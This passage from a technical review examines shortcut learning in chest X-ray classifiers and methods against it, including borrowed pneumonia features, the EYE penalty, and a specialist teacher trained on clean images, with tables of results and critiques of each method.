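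The main reason is that moving a network to a new hospital does not affect all patients equally. One network, trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding, wrongly gave that label to ill men and ill women in CheXpert at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Balancing the error rates at the first hospital did not affect how each group's images would change at the second.

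Choosing the network whose features revealed least about an attribute led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the hospital that supplied the training data. This held on average across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages instead of the 42 results.

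For X-rays with no finding, however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in how well their probabilities matched reality. A network also shouldn't always ignore demographics, because some, such as sex in breast cancer, are real causes of differences in risk. Yang and colleagues let the people who deploy a network decide which attributes it may use.

### Learning pneumonia before heart failure

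The link between hidden attributes and error gaps suggests working on the features themselves. Jabbour and colleagues tried to obtain cleaner features by learning them from a different diagnosis. Their target was heart failure, which doctors often have to distinguish from pneumonia in patients with acute respiratory failure. Both can involve fluid in the lungs, so a doctor looks for some of the same signs. The method has four steps:

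1. The team takes a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trains it on 14 findings in the two public X-ray datasets.
2. They train the whole network to detect pneumonia in the respiratory patients, in whom pneumonia has no link with the shortcut.
3. They freeze every layer except the last.
4. They fit the last layer to heart failure, using patients in whom the shortcut is present.

To create a shortcut, they selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure might be 63 or older and every other patient younger. In the 111 test patients, heart failure had no link with any of the attributes. The first five columns of this table give the AUROC for heart failure with each attribute as the shortcut. The last column shows how well the heart-failure score separated women from men after training with sex as the shortcut:

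| Training | Age | Sex | Obesity | Race | Pacemaker | Score's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Whole network, after public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

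The full method beat ordinary training for every attribute, but most of the gain came before the pneumonia step. With sex as the shortcut, pretraining on public X-rays and freezing the features raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.72, and learning to detect pneumonia raised it only to 0.73. The largest gain from that step was 0.06, for age, and the confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side. Some of the earlier gain may also have little to do with shortcuts, because several of these tests had only about 500 training patients, and any network trained on so few would benefit from pretraining on more X-rays.

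The last column shows that much of the shortcut survived. Sex and heart failure were not linked in the test patients, so a score based only on signs of heart failure should separate women from men with an AUROC close to 0.5. The final network scored 0.84, which made its score a better guide to a patient's sex than to heart failure. Training on pneumonia did not reward the network for relying on sex or for discarding that information. A pneumonia detector may even need to recognise breast tissue to avoid mistaking its shadow for disease.

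Selecting patients changes more than the shortcut, so Jabbour and colleagues also ran a test with the same images throughout. They applied a noise filter with one setting to patients with heart failure and a slightly different setting to the others. Depending on the settings, a network could detect the difference with an AUROC of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.98. These are the AUROCs for heart failure when the filter no longer indicated the diagnosis:

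| Training | Filter hard to detect | Moderate | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| No shortcut in the training data | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Borrowed features removed all of the damage from the filter that was hardest for the network to detect, about three quarters from the moderate one and about half from the easiest. The method helped least when the network could extract the shortcut most easily, as Hermann and colleagues' work on availability would predict.

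The team then varied the correlation between pneumonia and the filter in the pneumonia data from −1 to 1. A small correlation reduced performance only slightly. With the easy and moderate filters, learning pneumonia first still beat relying on the public X-rays alone. As the correlation grew in either direction, performance fell towards that of ordinary training. The direction did not matter because the network learns to detect the filter even when the shortcut is reversed, and the last layer can then use that feature with the opposite sign.

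Freezing matters because it limits what the network can learn from the skewed data. When Jabbour and colleagues unfroze more layers, performance generally fell. Training one network on pneumonia and heart failure at once also worked less well for most attributes, scoring 0.65 instead of 0.73 with sex as the shortcut. But freezing cannot remove a shortcut already in the features, so the frozen foundation models in Kina and Petersen's experiment still relied on chest drains.

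### Allowing features that nobody borrowed

A network restricted to borrowed features can miss evidence specific to the new diagnosis, just as a concept bottleneck misses findings not on its list. Wang and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which a network learned to recognise flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease partly from a narrowed windpipe, known as a sabre-sheath trachea. This is a documented sign of the disease, but most doctors would probably leave it out if asked what the network should look for.

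Concept credible models use both borrowed and newly learned features. The method starts from a causal diagram that divides an image into two parts. One part matters for the diagnosis Y and contains the known evidence C and the unnamed evidence U. The shortcut S affects only the other part, as when a scanner changes the grey tone of an X-ray but not the bones. During training, S also correlates with C and possibly with U. These correlations can vanish at another hospital, while the causal links stay the same.

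C can be a set of concept scores or the features of a network trained on a related diagnosis. Either way, it has to meet two conditions:

- Changing the shortcut must leave C unchanged. A different scanner, for example, does not give the patient a bone spur.
- Once C is known, the shortcut must add no information about the diagnosis.

If C changes with the shortcut, a network can rely on the shortcut through C. If the shortcut adds information beyond C, using it makes the network more accurate on the training data. This is the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues described. Nobody can test either condition without knowing what the shortcut is, so deciding whether they hold takes medical judgement.

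The model adds up weighted features from two sources. The weights θc apply to C, and the weights θx apply to the features of an ordinary network, which may contain both U and S. Training then minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · J

J = ‖θx‖₁ + √( ‖θx‖₁² + ‖θc‖₂² )

Here ‖θx‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in θx, and ‖θc‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights in θc. J, called the EYE penalty, penalizes features outside C more heavily because θx appears in it twice. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1 if it is on a feature in C and 2 if it is on any other feature.

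In the example from the first section, where S equals C throughout training, every predictor Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS fits the training data perfectly. For t between 0 and 1, the weights outside C add up to 1 + t, so the penalty is:

J = (1 + t) + √( (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² )

The penalty is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1. Negative values of t also give a larger penalty than t = 0. Minimising the penalty therefore removes the shortcut, whereas minimising the sum of squared weights led to equal reliance on C and S.

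The penalty also applies to U, but removing U increases the error. If U has unit variance, a predictor that uses only C has a penalty of 1 and a mean squared error of 1. With λ = 0.01, dropping U would lower the weighted penalty by about 0.014 and raise the error by 1, so training keeps U. Dropping S lowers the penalty without raising the error.

A large enough λ would also remove U. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the largest λ for which accuracy on validation images is not significantly worse than an ordinary network's. These images can contain the same shortcut as the training images, unlike the validation images in many of the experiments with explanation penalties.

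They also tried a simpler two-stage method that first fits a model to C alone and then trains a second model to predict what is left over. If U is unrelated to C and S, the remainder in the example is exactly U, and the second model gains nothing from the shortcut. If U instead has a correlation of 0.5 with C, and all variables have mean zero and unit variance, the first model gives C a weight of 1.5, because C also predicts part of U. The second model then has to subtract the extra 0.5, and it can use S for this as well as C. If it splits the correction equally, S gets a weight of −0.25. Training with the EYE penalty fits both sources of evidence together, so it still selects t = 0.

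*Learning Credible Models* (2017) introduced the penalty for linear models whose inputs experts can name directly. In one synthetic test, the "expert" features were chosen at random, so the choice was often wrong. The penalty still produced weights closer to the desired pattern than the alternatives did, with similar AUROCs, because the ordinary loss discourages a model from relying on a feature that does not predict the label. The loss does not offer this protection when an expert names a shortcut, because a shortcut does predict the label.

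### Birds in noisy photographs

Wang and colleagues first tested their models on the same 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues had used. The shortcut was the amount of noise in each photograph, which they linked to the bird's attributes and so indirectly to its species. For C, they used attribute predictions from a network whose training images all had the same noise level. The biased test photographs had the same link as the training ones, and the clean photographs had no added noise. These are the accuracies:

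| Model | Biased test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck (C only) | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary features and C, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Two stages | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The bottleneck avoided the shortcut but was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on the biased photographs. The two-stage model and the model trained with the EYE penalty matched the ordinary network on those photographs and beat the bottleneck on the clean ones, so they had learned useful evidence from outside C. Most of the gain over the ordinary network on the clean photographs came from access to C, which raised accuracy by 13.9 points without a penalty. The EYE penalty raised it by another 5.5.

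The researchers then broke each condition. When they trained the attribute predictor on photographs that contained the shortcut, both new models still outperformed the others unless the link was perfect. They also replaced more and more of C with random numbers, so that the noise level carried information that C lacked. The new models kept their advantage until nothing useful remained in C, and then performed like the ordinary network. These results are encouraging, but the test removed the shortcut instead of reversing it, and noise in a photograph is easier to separate from a bird than a patient's sex is from an X-ray.

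### Borrowing from the enlarged heart

For the medical test, Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in more than 100,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They used the 2,048 features in its last layer as C for detecting fluid in the lungs. They then removed some of the women with fluid and some of the men without it, until being male had a correlation of 0.65 with having fluid. If half the patients were men and half had fluid, 82.5% of the men and 17.5% of the women would have it, and predicting fluid from sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.825.

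They tested each model on sets of images in which this correlation ranged from 1 to −1. The EYE penalty consistently outperformed the ordinary network and the bottleneck. Its advantage was clearest over the bottleneck when the correlation resembled that in training, and over the ordinary network when the correlation reversed. But every method did much worse as the correlation weakened and reversed.

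Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure of the second condition, since sex in these data added information about fluid that C did not supply. The bottleneck's results suggest that C failed the first condition too. The bottleneck uses only the borrowed features, so if those features had contained no information about sex, changing the link between sex and fluid should have had little effect on it. The most natural explanation is that the enlarged-heart network had also learned to tell men from women.

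Enlarged hearts were almost equally common in men and women in the data (correlation −0.025), but the borrowed features may still contain information about sex. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on enlarged hearts retain such information, and Jabbour and colleagues found the same after training on pneumonia data with no link to sex. If C contains the shortcut, the EYE penalty may even make a model more likely to use it, because weights on C are penalized less.

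### A teacher trained on clean images

Another source of cleaner features is a small set of images for the same diagnosis from which somebody has removed the shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, use such a set to train a "specialist teacher". A second network, the student, then learns from a much larger set that still contains the shortcut. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. It works as follows:

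1. The researchers train the teacher on the clean images and freeze it.
2. They attach a small classifier, or probe, to several layers of each network. Each probe predicts the diagnosis from the features at that depth.
3. The student trains on the biased images. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus the difference between its predictions and the teacher's at each of those layers and at the final output.
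4. After each pass through the data, they refit the student's probes to its new features.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose an early layer of the teacher gives a collapsed lung a probability of 0.6. If the student's matching layer gives 0.7, the divergence is 0.02, but if a shortcut has already raised the student's probability to 0.99, the divergence is 0.46. The penalty therefore discourages the student from becoming confident at much earlier layers than the teacher. The team had found that shortcuts cause such early confidence. Noise spread across the image affected even the first layers, while a small square affected mainly the later ones.

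In one experiment, the networks had to detect collapsed lungs in CheXpert images with an artificial shortcut that matched the label perfectly in training. The teacher received 20% of the training images, without the shortcut. CutMix, in the table below, is a general method that replaces parts of training images with patches from others. The first three columns give AUROCs on CheXpert test images in which the shortcut was equally common in ill and healthy patients, and the last three give AUROCs on images from MIMIC-CXR:

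| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square | Noise, MIMIC | Fixed square, MIMIC | Moving square, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| CutMix | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.526 | 0.692 | 0.724 |
| Student with specialist teacher | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.761 | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |
| Ordinary, all images clean | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

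The student did about as well as a network trained entirely on clean images, including on X-rays from another hospital. Guidance at the intermediate layers was essential. When the student imitated only the teacher's final output, its AUROC on the CheXpert images with noise was 0.606. A teacher trained only on everyday photographs also helped less, giving the student an AUROC of 0.633.

The main comparisons leave out the teacher's own score, which makes the result harder to interpret. A student that copied its teacher and learned nothing from the biased images would also ignore the shortcut. If the teacher scored nearly as well alone, a hospital could use the teacher instead. For most of the experiments, the researchers also had validation images in which the shortcut was balanced. They did not use such images in a test on synthetic brain scans, where the shortcut was a subtle change in the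 shape of the brain. In that test, the student's error rates were much more even than an ordinary network's, but less even than those of a network trained on unbiased scans.

The clean set can be small. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. The set can also come from another hospital, although the teacher then needed more images. Keeping shortcuts out of the set is the stricter requirement. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images and none of its negative ones, the student performed noticeably worse. With the moving square, which is harder for a network to learn, even 15% contamination did little harm. Boland and colleagues recommend removing the most conspicuous shortcuts first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. They did not test the method on demographic shortcuts,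 which nobody can remove from an image in the same way.

### Checking the borrowed features

Medically related diagnoses may also share shortcuts, because diseases that share signs often occur in the same patients, who tend to be of similar ages and to receive similar care. In MIMIC-CXR, Jabbour and colleagues found that age correlated with an enlarged heart (0.22) and with fluid in the lungs (0.18), while sex had almost no correlation with either. Age would therefore probably have been a harder test of the enlarged-heart features than sex was. An unrelated diagnosis might share fewer shortcuts, but it would also provide less useful evidence.

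Borrowing features from a foundation model does not avoid the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model encoded much more about patients' demographics than radiologists could recognise. The model also missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists had.

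Developers can check for a suspected shortcut by training a classifier to predict it from the frozen features, as Yang and colleagues did. If even a flexible classifier fails on new patients, the last layer can make little use of the shortcut. If the classifier succeeds, developers still have to test the final score on patients in whom the shortcut and the disease are uncorrelated, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

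They can also try to erase the attribute. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, altered frozen features so that no linear classifier could recover the patient's sex, race or age from the data used to fit the erasure. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often a network classified ill patients as healthy. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute, so erasure is safer when the diagnosis uses a single linear layer than when it uses a deeper network. The researchers also fitted the erasure on all their patients, including the test patients, so the result does not show how well it would work for new ones.

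Each of these checks requires a record of the attribute, but the EYE penalty was meant for shortcuts that nobody has identified. For unidentified shortcuts, developers can learn the borrowed features at a second hospital with different machines and habits, then run an external test at a third. This would still miss a shortcut that all three hospitals share.
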